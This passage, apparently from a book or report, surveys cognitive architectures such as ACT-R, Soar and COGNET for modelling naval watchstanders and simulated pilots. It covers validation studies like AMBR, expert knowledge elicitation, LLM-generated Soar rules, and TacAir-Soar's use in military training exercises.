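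A full ACT-R model also adds random noise and a contribution from whatever the person is attending to. If no memory reaches a threshold, retrieval fails. With a threshold of −1 and nothing added, the watchstander in the example would recall the report at first but not five minutes later, so the 3.3 seconds would never occur. Noise can also push a similar memory above the right one, so the model gives another aircraft's altitude. Such mix-ups resemble the confused track numbers that the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress researchers saw in real watchstanders.

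Soar's semantic memory uses base-level activation too, but this does not make a Soar agent forget a report that is still in working memory, because the agent does not need to retrieve it. Soar can remove items from working memory when their activation gets too low, though Laird says that agents rarely use this option.

### The 1998 verdict

The National Research Council reviewed eleven architectures and found that nearly every useful aspect of human behaviour was covered by at least one of them. It complained, however, that "the architectures are not validated". Researchers had tested many of the parts, such as models of reaction time, well, but had seldom tested a whole architecture, and little was known about how the parts behaved together.

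The strongest evidence that the architectures matched human behaviour came from the tasks least like a watchstander's job. Researchers had compared EPIC rigorously with people, but only on small laboratory and computer tasks, and nobody had yet applied it to a realistic military one. Most ACT-R models also dealt with small problems. Soar had run at full military scale, flying simulated aircraft in large exercises, and the Council considered its behaviour believable. However, its learning was switched off in those exercises, and modellers had not yet added the effects of stress or tiredness to Soar or to most of the other architectures.

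When developers did test complete models, they mostly asked experts for their opinions rather than comparing the models with records of human performance. The Council therefore advised users to be very cautious.

COGNET, the architecture that had supplied surrogate operators for submarine warfare simulators, had passed a better test. Its developers built a model of an anti-submarine operator and checked whether it could predict which task a real operator would do next. It predicted 90% of the tasks in the problems they had used to build it, and 94% in four new ones, on average more than five minutes ahead. It is encouraging that the model did no worse on the new problems. However, anti-submarine warfare develops over hours, so five minutes' warning is less impressive than it would be in air defence. The percentages also count only the tasks that operators performed, so a model that predicted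 far too many tasks could still score well. A user would want to know how often it predicted tasks that operators did not perform.

The Council recommended that the military continue using an architecture only if it had been validated. It also wanted researchers to build rival models of the same job and compare them with data from exercises and simulators.

### Four models of the same controller

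The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory followed this advice in its Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project. Gluck, Pew and Young (2005), in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, explain that every team had to model the same task, which previous comparisons had not required. BBN Technologies moderated the project, designed the experiments, supplied the simulation and collected most of the human data. The four teams used ACT-R, COGNET, a combination of EPIC and Soar, and D-COG, the laboratory's own architecture.

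The task was simplified air traffic control. A controller looked after one square of airspace, accepting aircraft from neighbouring controllers, welcoming them, handing them on and answering requests to speed up. Each job took several messages, with waits for replies, so the controller had to keep track of unfinished jobs while starting others. In the harder version, the controller worked out from scrolling text which aircraft needed attention. In the easier one, an aircraft changed colour on the radar display according to the action it needed. Each version ran at three speeds, giving the controller 10, 7.5 or 5 minutes for the same amount of work. The moderators recorded penalty points for late or missing actions, response times, and people's ratings of their own workload.

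*The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data. This shows that each architecture could represent a person handling several tasks at once. But it does little to help a buyer choose between them, since it suggests that the experiment was not hard enough to distinguish between their theories.

Lebiere, who helped to develop ACT-R, reports that his team's model had 36 simple rules. The team took almost all the numerical settings from earlier models and estimated only two from the new data: 1 second for a mouse action and 0.5 seconds for a basic look at the screen. The most important rule for multitasking interrupted the current task whenever a message appeared in another window. About two years earlier, the National Research Council had listed ACT-R as the only architecture that did not allow interruptions,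 so this was a worthwhile test of whether ACT-R could handle them without changes to the architecture itself.

The team ran the model 48 times, the same number of times as people had done the task. The model's average penalties matched people's well, including the extra difficulty of the text version and the effect of speed on it. The model also came close to the human results on eight types of error, and on how response times grew with the number of other events a controller had to handle first. At the middle speed of the text version, the spread of the model's scores almost matched the human spread, apart from two outliers. At the highest speed, the spread covered much of the human range but was slightly too high.

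These are good results for so few adjustments, but the paper does not specify which scenarios they come from. The moderators gave the teams human data for one set of scenarios to tune their models, and withheld the human data for another set until after the formal comparison. A fit to the withheld data would be much stronger evidence.

The workload result is weaker. ACT-R has no built-in definition of workload, so Lebiere defined it as the share of time the model spent on activities he considered demanding, and scaled the result to match the rating scale. This reproduced the main differences in people's ratings. But when researchers later repeated the task with eye tracking, people's ratings, ACT-R's predictions and an index based on the eye data seemed to measure different things.

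### When the task changed

AMBR's second experiment added a learning task, in which pilots asked to change altitude and the controller had to discover from feedback which requests to accept. The correct answer depended on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence, each with two possible values, giving eight combinations. Gluck and Pew describe three versions of the problem in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*. In the easiest, only one property mattered. In the middle version, a rule based on one property had exceptions. In the hardest, there was no rule, so the controller had to memorise the combinations. Controllers dealt with 16 requests in each ten-minute trial, along with 0, 12 or 16 handovers of aircraft. Ninety people took part, ten in each of the nine conditions.

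The change immediately showed that some of the architectures had no means of learning categories, and their teams had to add one. An architecture that needs new mechanisms for each new kind of task is less convincing as a general theory, though it is reasonable to add a missing ability once and keep it. The team using EPIC and Soar made a better case for generality by keeping its air traffic model almost unchanged and attaching an existing Soar model of how people learn concepts.

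The teams had the human learning data while they were building their models, so everybody expected the models to fit it fairly well. In the stricter transfer test that followed, the models had to predict how people would apply what they had learned to further requests, and the moderators did not supply the human answers in advance. Their predictions were much less accurate than their fit to the learning data. There was no sign of this in the learning curves, so a training simulator's designer who saw only the curves would have overestimated the models.

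Some more recent military work has stopped short of a transfer test. In *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023) built an ACT-R model of a battery of surveillance tasks. Each person noted a coloured letter, searched for it on a crowded display, listened for it on several noisy radio channels, and then made a decision from the combined evidence. The model was meant to inform an "autonomous manager", software that moves tasks between team members when one becomes overloaded.

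Eight people did an easy and a hard version for 30 minutes each. The model correctly ranked the four tasks by both accuracy and response time, and reproduced people's slower responses in the hard version. But Stevens and colleagues fitted it to the averages from these same eight people, and had no separate data to test it on.

They also had little evidence on workload, which is the measure the autonomous manager would use. The model predicted about a fifth more workload in the hard version than in the easy one. They describe a slight trend in the same direction in people's own ratings, but the averages they print are lower for the hard version (59.0) than for the easy one (60.1), and the difference is far too small to mean anything. They call the findings preliminary and were collecting more data. Until a larger sample shows that the model can track workload, a manager that relied on it might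 take work away from the wrong person.

### Can a modeller fit anything?

Suppose watchstanders in the remembered report example take 1.2 seconds to recall the report, instead of the predicted 0.84. The modeller can make the model fit by raising F from 0.35 to 0.5 seconds, so a single measurement of recall time cannot count against the model.

A second measurement is harder to fit. The new value of F also raises the prediction for recall after the delay, from 3.3 to 4.7 seconds, because in the formula recall slows by a factor of 3.9 whatever F is. If real watchstanders take only 2 seconds after the delay, no value of F will fit both results. But the modeller can still add task knowledge, such as a rule that makes the watchstander silently repeat the report. One repetition 50 seconds before the question lowers the prediction to 2 seconds. Watchstanders may do this, but nobody can see them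 doing it.

In 1995 the psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice questioned how much of Soar was psychological theory and how much was detail of the program. The problem is especially serious for Soar because so much of a model's behaviour comes from rules that its author writes. A good match with human behaviour might be due to the author's skill, and after a bad match the author can always write different rules. *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures* adds that different models may produce the same behaviour, and that modellers have no quantitative measure of validity for choosing between them.

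Defenders have three replies, all of which require modellers to give up some freedom. One is to fix the parameters in advance. Lebiere's team fixed nearly all of theirs, and deliberately wrote the simplest model that suited ACT-R without first studying people's strategies. Lebiere argues that if such a "natural" model fits, it is more likely to generalise than one adjusted until it matched. This is reasonable, although modellers might disagree about what is natural.

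Modellers can also reply by testing the model in new conditions, as COGNET's developers and the AMBR moderators did. In the example, the modeller could keep the repetition rule and predict what happens when the watchstander has to talk continuously during the delay, which should prevent silent repetition. If recall then slows to nearly 5 seconds, the result gives the rule some support.

The remaining reply is that evidence accumulates across tasks. Any single model may succeed because of convenient assumptions, but these are harder to hide when the same memory formula has to account for forgotten reports, air traffic control and mental arithmetic. This was Newell's hope for unified theories. It works only if modellers carry their assumptions over from one task to the next, as the EPIC and Soar team did with its concept learning model. Otherwise, many successful models in one architecture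 may have little in common except the programming language.

The replies have not ended the argument. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science (2025)* reports substantial debate about whether psychological theories generalise and whether data constrain models tightly enough. The debate applies to other approaches as well as to architectures.

### Prediction without an architecture

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Marcel Binz and colleagues, presents Centaur, a version of Meta's large language model Llama trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Given a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

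Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also did well when they changed a task's story or structure, or used a kind of task that was not in the training data. No cognitive architecture has shown comparable accuracy over so many experiments, so Centaur is a serious challenge to the idea that good general prediction requires explicit mechanisms of memory and choice.

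The main objection to Centaur is that it predicts behaviour without explaining it. ACT-R's formula explains the slow answer about the altitude, and the explanation suggests keeping the report on display. Centaur's prediction comes from billions of numerical weights that do not correspond to anything a console designer could change. Binz and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found choices that Centaur predicted well but an existing psychological model predicted badly, and used them to improve that model.

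Later tests have raised doubts about whether Centaur behaves like a person beyond the choices it learned from. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option. Centaur often kept giving answers that suited the original task, which suggests it relied more on patterns in the records than on the instructions.

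The digit result matters most for military use, because a model that remembers digits almost perfectly is a poor guide to when a watchstander will forget a track number. Navies also lack the millions of recorded identification decisions needed to train their own model, and most of their records come from exercises rather than the rare emergencies they worry about. Still, if a planner only needs to forecast simple choices, accuracy matters more than explaining the mechanism, and the planner should choose an architecture only if it predicts the planner's own data better than a model like Centaur does.

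### Checks to ask for

A buyer should first find out which data the modeller held back. Leaving out some participants, as in Centaur's main test, tests whether a model can predict the behaviour of new people in a familiar experiment. A navy considering a new console or a smaller crew needs predictions for a situation nobody has yet observed, so the modeller should leave out whole conditions. AMBR's transfer test was more demanding than its withheld air traffic scenarios, which covered the same range of behaviour as the practice ones. The modeller should also record the predictions before anyone releases the human results, because small adjustments are easy to justify afterwards.

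Comparing the types of error that a model and people make tests the model better than comparing their average scores. A model that never forgot an aircraft but clicked slowly could collect the same penalty total as a person who clicked quickly and forgot two. A planner who relied on that model would spend money on faster controls when the crew needed a better reminder. In Lebiere's results, the match on eight types of error is therefore more persuasive than the match on total penalties. For air defence, the buyer would want to compare which aircraft the model and the crew misidentify, and whether they mistake friendly aircraft for hostile ones or the reverse.

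A model's account of differences between people needs a separate test, because chance alone can produce a realistic spread of scores. All 48 of Lebiere's runs used an identical model, and the spread came from random noise, whose effects grew as one missed deadline led to another. Real controllers also differ in lasting ways, so someone who struggles in one scenario will probably struggle in the next. ACT-R can represent this by varying a single parameter for working memory capacity. Lebiere suggests estimating that parameter from a person's performance on one task and using it to predict their performance on another. A navy could use this method to select operators, but only after showing that its predictions hold for individuals.

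Expert review is the cheapest check and often the only one available for a rare event. Experienced officers are good at spotting behaviour no crew would produce, such as a warning on the wrong radio frequency. But they may approve a model because it follows doctrine, even where tired crews do not. The review is more informative if the officers see recordings of real crews and of the model without knowing which is which. If they cannot tell them apart, the model is probably believable enough for training, but its error rates could still be wrong.

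## Turning an operator's knowledge into a working model

Experienced watch officers know far more about aircraft than they can write down. Soar starts without common sense, so a modeller has to find out what the officers know and turn it into rules. The usual approach is cognitive task analysis, a set of interview and observation methods for learning what people notice, judge and decide in their work. A list of duties would include querying unknown aircraft, but a cognitive task analysis should also establish what makes an officer doubt that an aircraft on an airline route is an airliner.

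### Bounding the job

The modeller first decides how much of the job to include. Oeltjen (2003), in *A Comparison of Computational Cognitive Models*, modelled a submarine's officer of the deck, who directs the boat's movements during a watch. He reduced the job to four goals: avoid running aground, avoid collisions, stay inside the assigned area and reach a destination. He left out supervising people and answering to the captain, which made the job small enough for him to model it in two kinds of software and compare the results.

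The model's boundary can exclude something the decision depends on. If a model of an air-defence team has no link to civil air traffic controllers, the simulated team cannot ask them about a suspicious airliner, which a real team might do first. The simulated team may then send more radio warnings than a real one would, and adjusting the model's rules will not fix that.

The modeller should also decide at this stage how much the program has to explain. According to Oeltjen, a program that controls opposing forces only has to behave as its users expect, but one that tutors students should be able to give detailed reasons for each action, such as what it detected and what it predicted. A rule that goes straight from "low and closing" to "report as a threat" might be good enough for a simulated enemy, but it would give a tutor very little reasoning to explain to students.

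### Finding out what experts know

Experts often have trouble describing how they think. The psychologist Gary Klein discovered this in his first interview for a study of high-stakes decisions. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts that a fire chief told him, "I don't make decisions." The chief said he just followed protocol, but he had to qualify this when Klein asked to see the protocol.

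A naval officer asked how she identifies aircraft may recite the published procedure. Interviewers learn more by asking about one difficult incident. In the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed, the expert first tells the whole story, and then she and the interviewer put the events on a timeline. At each point where she could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen next and what a novice would have missed. Finally, the interviewer changes a detail and asks whether she would still have done the same thing.

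Hindsight distorts these accounts, since an officer who knows how an incident ended may remember becoming suspicious earlier than she did. Watching a crew in a simulator gives the modeller a reliable record of what they did and when, but not of what they noticed and decided to ignore. Replaying a recording of the session to the crew and asking about each moment helps with both problems, though it takes a lot of time from people who have little to spare.

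Practice sometimes differs from doctrine. Suppose the procedure calls for a radio warning at each of three ranges, but busy crews regularly skip the middle one. A model that predicts how crews perform should skip it too. A simulated colleague for trainees should probably follow the procedure, because trainees will copy what the colleague does. For a decision aid, the modeller has to find out whether crews skip the warning because it is useless or because they are overloaded, and experts may disagree about the reason.

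### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein's recognition-primed decision model explains the fire chief's remark. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as an example of a familiar type. She then knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and which action usually works. If everything fits, she takes that action. If the situation is unclear, she gathers more information or looks for a story that would explain the cues.

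Sometimes the operator recognises the situation but doubts the usual action, so she imagines carrying it out. If she foresees no problem, she does it. Otherwise, she changes the action or moves on to the next one that comes to mind. She takes the first action that seems good enough without comparing the alternatives side by side, so it may not feel to her like making a decision.

Oeltjen contrasts this with rational choice theory, in which the decision-maker lists several actions and picks the best. Most computer models had followed that theory, partly because it converts easily into a program that searches through possible situations. Recognition is harder to program because the modeller has to represent past experience and how a novice becomes an expert. In 2003, Oeltjen wrote that nobody had yet built a computer model of decision-making based on recognition.

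An expert can also misread a situation, as the watchstanders who kept their first threat assessment through a whole scenario may have done. In Klein's model, the expert's expectations about what should happen next protect against this error, because an unexpected event should make her reassess the situation. A modeller should therefore ask about expectations as carefully as about actions, since a program that stores only which action goes with which situation cannot detect that an event is unexpected.

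### Writing the account as rules

Suppose an officer describes an unidentified aircraft that was flying along a civil air route, well above 10,000 feet, and then began to descend. The incident is invented, but her account contains everything that Klein's model calls for:

| What the modeller looks for | What the officer said |
|---|---|
| Expectation | An airliner on this route stays at its cruising altitude |
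| Cue | It was descending, with no airfield ahead |
| Goal | Find out whether it was an airliner without alarming the pilot |
| Action | Ask civil air traffic control about the flight |

The modeller can combine the expectation and the cue in one rule and use another to propose the action as a Soar operator:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE: the officer's account as rules

IF    a contact is on a civil air route
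AND   it is descending
AND   no airfield lies ahead of it
THEN  mark it "odd for an airliner"

IF    a contact is marked "odd for an airliner"
AND   "asked air traffic control" is "no"
THEN  propose ask-air-traffic-control
```

The first difficulty is defining "descending". If the modeller counts any drop since the last radar report, small errors in the measured altitude will make the mark, and the proposal that depends on it, appear and disappear. If asking air traffic control takes several steps, Soar will then keep abandoning the request halfway. The modeller could instead require a drop of 1,000 feet within half a minute, but the officer never mentioned a number and may never have thought of one. It is easier to show her recorded tracks and ask her to point to when she would become suspicious.

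The new rules may also interact badly with old ones. In the earlier aircraft example, Soar learned by chunking to give call-by-radio a "best" preference whenever the crew has time to question an aircraft that it has not yet called. It learned this rule before the modeller added ask-air-traffic-control. The rule still matches, so Soar calls the aircraft by radio first, which the officer wanted to avoid. No impasse occurs to reveal the problem, so the modeller has to notice the behaviour, delete the learned rule and let Soar learn again with the new option available.

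Oeltjen wrote his rule-based model in JESS, a general-purpose rule language, and settled conflicts between rules by giving them priorities. The ranking is easy to follow with four goals, but every new rule needs a place in it. Soar's preferences let the modeller compare two particular Soar operators without ranking the others, though the modeller still has to work out which existing choices each addition will affect.

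### Running scenarios and revising

After writing the rules, the modeller runs the program through scenarios to look for gaps. Soar makes some gaps easy to find, because an impasse for which the modeller has written no substate rules usually means that knowledge is missing. The modeller can then ask about the missing knowledge in the next interview.

When the program makes a wrong choice without stopping, the mistake is harder to find, and somebody who knows the job has to watch the runs to catch it. Oeltjen's rule-based model could report the facts and rules it was using, and he concluded that explanations must be useful. An officer reviewing a run can quickly judge "descending, no airfield ahead", but could not make sense of a list of several hundred rule names.

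Every correction can break something that used to work, so the modeller should rerun the old scenarios after each change. The modeller also needs to keep some scenarios back for a final test.

### Cranfield's RPD-Soar agent

*Command agents with human-like decision making strategies*, a thesis from Cranfield University, presents RPD-Soar, a Soar version of Klein's model. It addresses a common complaint that simulated commanders lack the variability, flexibility and adaptability of real ones. An opponent that always responds the same way is easy to beat after a few exercises, and trainees may learn to beat the program instead of learning tactics.

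Soar suits Klein's model quite well. Matching rules to the current situation can serve as recognition, and look-ahead in a substate can serve as mental simulation. In the aircraft example, Soar already stopped at the first option that succeeded and never evaluated keep-watching. To follow Klein, a modeller mainly has to make Soar try the most typical action first. RPD-Soar simulates applicable courses of action in this way, which lets it use its existing knowledge in new situations. Chunking then turns the results into rules, so the agent relies less on simulation as it gains experience.

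The Cranfield researchers tested the agent on typical tactical problems facing a commander. They checked whether it recognised a situation when the context changed, whether its way of deciding changed with experience, whether it learned, and whether behaviour varied, both between agents representing different commanders and between one agent's repeated attempts. They report success on all four. Behaviour varied because the agent chose among reasonable courses of action that were not always the best available.

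They conclude that the results clearly demonstrate improved realism, but these experiments cannot establish that. The agent varied its choices, but a model can vary too much, or in ways that no commander would. To check this, the researchers would need to give real commanders the same problems and compare the range of answers. The tests show that Soar can run the whole of Klein's process, including the shift from working things out to recognising them, which goes a good way towards answering Oeltjen's doubts.

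The current version of Soar does not learn from reasoning that involved a random choice. A modeller rebuilding the agent in this version would therefore have to keep randomness out of the mental simulation or accept that the agent learns less from the simulation.

### What hand-written knowledge costs, and how language models might help

Every interview remark needs this treatment, and the simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar needed thousands of rules. The work requires someone who understands both Soar and the job, and they must go back to the experts whenever tactics or equipment change. Several groups have therefore tried to obtain some of the knowledge from large language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about how people do things.

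*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, an earlier strategy by the Soar researchers James Kirk, Robert Wray and John Laird. In STARS, the agent analyses a language model's responses, repairs them and selects one that fits its own circumstances. For example, if a language model suggests sending a helicopter to look at an aircraft, a program using STARS aboard a ship without a helicopter should reject the suggestion or replace it with something the ship can do. This check catches advice that is impossible to follow, but it may miss bad advice that the ship can follow.

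In the other effort, the three researchers used a language model to turn an ordinary description of a problem into a partly formal specification that an architecture can start from. This would save work at the beginning of modelling, but someone who knows the job would still need to check that the specification describes the right problem.

Yuan and colleagues consider most earlier work of this kind conceptual, with only preliminary experiments. In their own system, NL2GenSym, a language model writes complete Soar rules, using Soar syntax and example rules that it looks up in a reference library. The rules then run in Soar, and a language model acting as critic examines the results and suggests corrections. The cycle repeats, with the best rules so far added to the library as examples.

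They tested it on 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring out exactly one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. A set of rules failed if it had not solved its puzzle after 500,000 decision cycles. For comparison, the researchers wrote a basic set of rules by hand. These are the numbers of puzzles solved:

| Source of the rules | 30 hard puzzles | Other 70 puzzles | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
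| Written by hand | 14 | 70 | 84 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini | 23 | 63 | 86 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen | 26 | 65 | 91 |

The whole gain comes from the hard puzzles, and on the others the hand-written rules were more reliable. NL2GenSym's main advantage is efficiency. Its successful rules took an average of about 14 cycles with Gemini and 16 with Qwen, against about 27,000 for the hand-written ones, which had no strategy for choosing between moves. For one puzzle, NL2GenSym produced rules that predicted the result of each move and prohibited any that led back to an earlier position. A competent Soar programmer would probably have added such rules too, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage.

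Without an example to follow, the language models alone produced no working rules for any puzzle. With the hand-written set as their one example, Gemini solved 55 puzzles and Qwen solved 66, even though this Gemini model was larger than the one inside NL2GenSym. Removing the critic lowered NL2GenSym's score by 23 percentage points. NL2GenSym also started from the hand-written set, so it improved rules that already solved most of the puzzles, and a navy would still have to pay somebody to write the first working set.

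*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Soar program that recommends films and local businesses and uses a language model while it runs. The program starts with about 500 rules generated by the language model DeepSeek-V3. When Soar reaches an impasse, the program sends the model the user's profile, the goal, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. It then converts the reply into a new rule, so that it need not query the model again.

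On one set of film ratings, CogRec's first ten suggestions included the right film in 31.2% of cases. The figure was 29.6% for the best competing system, 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 5.1% for Soar alone. Across three datasets, CogRec beat the best competitor by 4% to 9% in relative terms. Soar's poor score is weak evidence about hand-written knowledge in general, because that version had only about 20 rules. When Hu and colleagues switched off the learning of new rules, CogRec did little better than the language model alone. With learning on, it needed to consult the language model less and less often.

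Hu and colleagues also claim that CogRec's recommendations are easy to explain because anyone can trace the rules behind them, but they support this with a single worked case. Their example of a learned rule also casts doubt on the claim. The language model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* on the grounds that the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk, and CogRec turns these two reasons into the rule's conditions. Ordinary chunking finds the conditions by tracing what Soar actually used. CogRec instead takes them from the language model's explanation of its own answer, which, like the fire chief's explanation, may leave out what determined it.

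None of these results by itself shows that a method is fit for military use. In a water-jug puzzle, the program has complete information and can check its own answer, and a bad film recommendation does little harm. In air defence, the evidence may be missing or deliberately misleading, and nobody can tell the program the right answer while it is deciding. Yuan and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, list target identification as a possible use of their system but acknowledge that the puzzles may not reflect the ambiguity and noise of real problems.

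The reasons for inspecting the rules Soar learns before using them apply even more strongly to rules written by a language model. For now, it is more cautious to have the language model draft rules that an expert inspects and the modeller runs through scenarios.

### What language agents keep from the older architectures

Some developers do without Soar and build language agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps and other software carries them out. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares ten older architectures with general software for running such agents and with 42 more specialised systems, as of July 2026. It finds that many of the older architectures' mechanisms have reappeared, often because developers reinvented them independently. For example, language agents can learn which memories to keep and can turn successful behaviour into reusable skills.

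The links between the mechanisms have survived less well. In Soar, an impasse leads to a protected substate and then to a learned rule that keeps the conditions behind the result. The review finds parts of this sequence in separate systems. PALADIN classifies errors and looks up a remedy for each, Shepherd can try something in a separate branch and undo it, and Reflexion uses past failures to change what an agent does later. None of the systems reviewed combines all the parts, so an agent may apply a remedy before the diagnosis has been confirmed.

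Newer systems learn what to store and retrieve, but unlike ACT-R, they don't combine a memory's accessibility, its retrieval time and the value of the resulting action in one calculation. To predict a watchstander's slow answer, a modeller would have to add the delay separately.

These findings are provisional. One person did the coding, and the review does not claim that restoring the missing links would make agents perform better. Some of the gaps may close quickly. The review began with six candidate gaps and dropped one after finding that a system called GraSP already selected skills, checked each step, repaired failures and made a new plan when repairs did not work.

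The loss of conditions would matter most to a watch team. In the aircraft example, Soar learned to call an unknown aircraft before reporting it, but only when there was time to question it. A language agent might store this lesson as "call unknown aircraft before reporting them". If an aircraft then appeared ten miles away, the agent could follow that advice and delay the report.

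## Simulated pilots and commanders in training and wargames

Soar first ran at full military scale in exercises, where a faulty rule does less harm than aboard a warship on patrol. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began work on the program, TacAir-Soar, in 1992 to fly simulated combat aircraft alongside and against human pilots.

Trainers already had computer-controlled forces. These could drive from point to point in formation or fire at an enemy, but a person at a console had to make any decision that took judgement, such as how to place vehicles on a hill so that they covered each other. Training that person took about six months, and a busy battle could overload them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was planning a simulated battle with about 50,000 vehicles, aircraft and soldiers but could afford only about 1,000 people to play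 them, so the rest had to operate without a human controller.

The existing programs were also poor opponents. Jones, Tambe and colleagues observe in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (1993) that trainees soon recognise automated aircraft and exploit their known weaknesses.

### How TacAir-Soar flew a mission

By 1997 TacAir-Soar had over 4,500 production rules and more than 400 Soar operators. Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, explain that they arranged this knowledge as goals within goals, because U.S. military experts and manuals describe missions that way. A simulated pilot attacking an enemy aircraft might have these goals active at once:

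```
destroy the target
    use weapons against the target
        fire a Sidewinder missile
```

Suppose the radar now shows the enemy turning. One rule calculates a new attack heading. Another combines the new positions with the goal of firing a Sidewinder, a short-range missile, and determines that the target is out of range. A third rule then proposes the longer-range Sparrow. The pilot would have kept the Sidewinder if the enemy had turned only slightly, while a hard defensive turn might have affected the higher goals and led to a different tactic. Because the active goals determine which events matter, the program can react quickly without replanning the mission every time a radar contact moves.

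Where they could, the developers wrote down the reason for a tactic and let the tactic follow from it. In one of their first scenarios, a fighter intercepts an aircraft that flies straight and does not fight back, such as a cargo plane. The fighter carries long-, medium- and short-range missiles. It has to assume that each shot will miss, so it has to manoeuvre for the next one while firing. It cannot take the shortest route to the target, because it needs room to turn in behind it for the short-range shot.

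The early version of TacAir-Soar contained the knowledge that the fighter needs room to turn, so a fighter that lost its chance for the medium-range shot could still get back into a good position for the short-range one. A fixed instruction to keep a certain distance to one side would have worked only if everything went to plan.

The simulator gave TacAir-Soar the altitude as a number and each radar contact as a set of symbols for heading, range and so on, so the program did not need vision. TacAir-Soar output a desired speed, heading and altitude, and the simulator calculated how to move the aircraft's controls. This interface was enough for most missions. Some bombing attacks, in which the pilot flies in low, climbs to find the target and then dives at it, needed finer control, so the developers extended both the interface and the simulator.

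### Orders by radio

A simulated pilot needs somebody at a console if it cannot take new orders in flight. TacAir-Soar received each radio message as a list of words, which its rules compared with a large set of sentence templates. An order that matched a template changed the pilot's goals in the same way as any other new information. Simulated pilots used the same radio to coordinate with each other.

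Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, describe a 1998 demonstration, Coyote, in which people talked to the simulated pilots. Speech software turned spoken orders into text and read the replies aloud. Air controllers in New Mexico directed TacAir-Soar aircraft in a continuous air battle. In another part, a person in an F-16 simulator led a TacAir-Soar wingman, and new pilots could do this after five minutes' training in the vocabulary.

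One pilot's orders were too imprecise, and his simulated wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn west, it acknowledged the call, asked him for an authentication code and kept flying as before. This was the correct procedure for an order from an unknown source. Once he gave the right code, the wingman turned and rejoined him.

Nielsen and his co-authors think standard phrases make the language problem manageable, since military pilots learn a set of short code words for radio use. A year earlier, Jones and Laird wrote that no human sticks to those phrases in real combat, so the templates worked between programs but failed with people. Coyote does not refute this, because the pilots in it had just learned which words the program would accept. Trainees under pressure would have to remember to speak to a simulated wingman differently from a real one, which is a bad habit to teach.

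### Forty-eight hours of continuous flying

The program rehearsed in November 1994 in an exercise with about 2,000 simulated and real vehicles at 19 sites in the United States and Europe. TacAir-Soar aircraft flew on all four days and more than once shot down aircraft flown by people in simulators. Missile batteries that the developers had not known about shot down some of the TacAir-Soar aircraft, and human pilots did things nobody had planned for.

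The training exercise Synthetic Theater of War 1997 took place from 29 to 31 October 1997. According to Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999), in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, it ran for 48 hours without a break, and TacAir-Soar flew every U.S. fixed-wing aircraft in it. By then the program could carry out most of the missions the U.S. military flies in such aircraft. They say the innovation was mainly in scale and in getting many abilities to work together.

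That is a fair description and a considerable achievement. An air force needs pilots for every kind of mission, and a program that handled only dogfights would have left most of the work to human controllers. Two days of continuous flying also produce combinations of events that no designer would think to test. But an exercise on this scale mainly tests whether the simulated pilots can keep doing their jobs. Someone has to watch them closely to find out whether they do those jobs as people would.

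### What "looks human" meant

Military experts judged TacAir-Soar by watching its aircraft manoeuvre, fire weapons and talk to each other, without seeing its step-by-step reasoning. Jones and Laird explain that the experts judged behaviour correct if it fitted a plausible plan that a human expert might carry out. This standard is sensible for a training opponent, but it is lenient because many different plans are plausible, and it does not measure how often real pilots would choose each of them.

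Jones and Laird wanted to claim that TacAir-Soar was a model of how pilots think. They accept that good behaviour seen from outside does not establish this. They argue that the program had little room to reason very differently from a pilot, because it received roughly the information a pilot gets from a cockpit, gave roughly the same commands and had to decide under similar time pressure.

Jones and Laird report that every change that made the program faster also seemed to make it more like a person. They had expected to sacrifice realism for speed, because they planned to run more than 200 aircraft at once on as few computers as possible for the 1997 exercise. The program originally calculated detailed geometry for every aircraft it could detect, so it slowed down as their number grew. To speed it up, for example, the developers had it sort contacts into three levels of attention and calculate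 only what each level required. People focus their attention too, though Jones and Laird admit that the mechanism is probably quite different.

Another of their changes, by contrast, made the simulated pilots less like human ones. When a simulated pilot turned hard to avoid a missile, several contacts could vanish from its radar together, and estimating where they had all gone used up its processing time. The developers instead had the interface keep an imaginary radar blip moving for each lost aircraft. Jones and Laird suggest that real radars might offer pilots the same help, and they may well be right. But a simulated pilot with this aid will not forget a lost contact, as a person who loses six in a hard turn might, so it is harder to surprise than the people it stands in for.

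The model left out eye movements, hand movements and garbled radio messages, on the grounds that expert pilots have practised these routines enough to need little thought. It also did not learn, but Jones and Laird hoped to use the finished expert model as a target for a later program that would learn the skill for itself. The 1993 plans had included limits on attention and slower thinking under high g-forces. The simulated aircraft did avoid turns that a human body could not withstand, but TacAir-Soar pilots never tired, so their performance did not decline over successive sorties.

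### When the simulated pilots did too well

In July 1998 the U.S. Air Force used TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner, a five-day training exercise for fighter crews and airborne controllers. Each strike formation had only four crewed F-16 simulators, so TacAir-Soar filled the other places and flew more than 200 sorties in the week. Its aircraft were meant to fly under escort and attack air defences and airfields.

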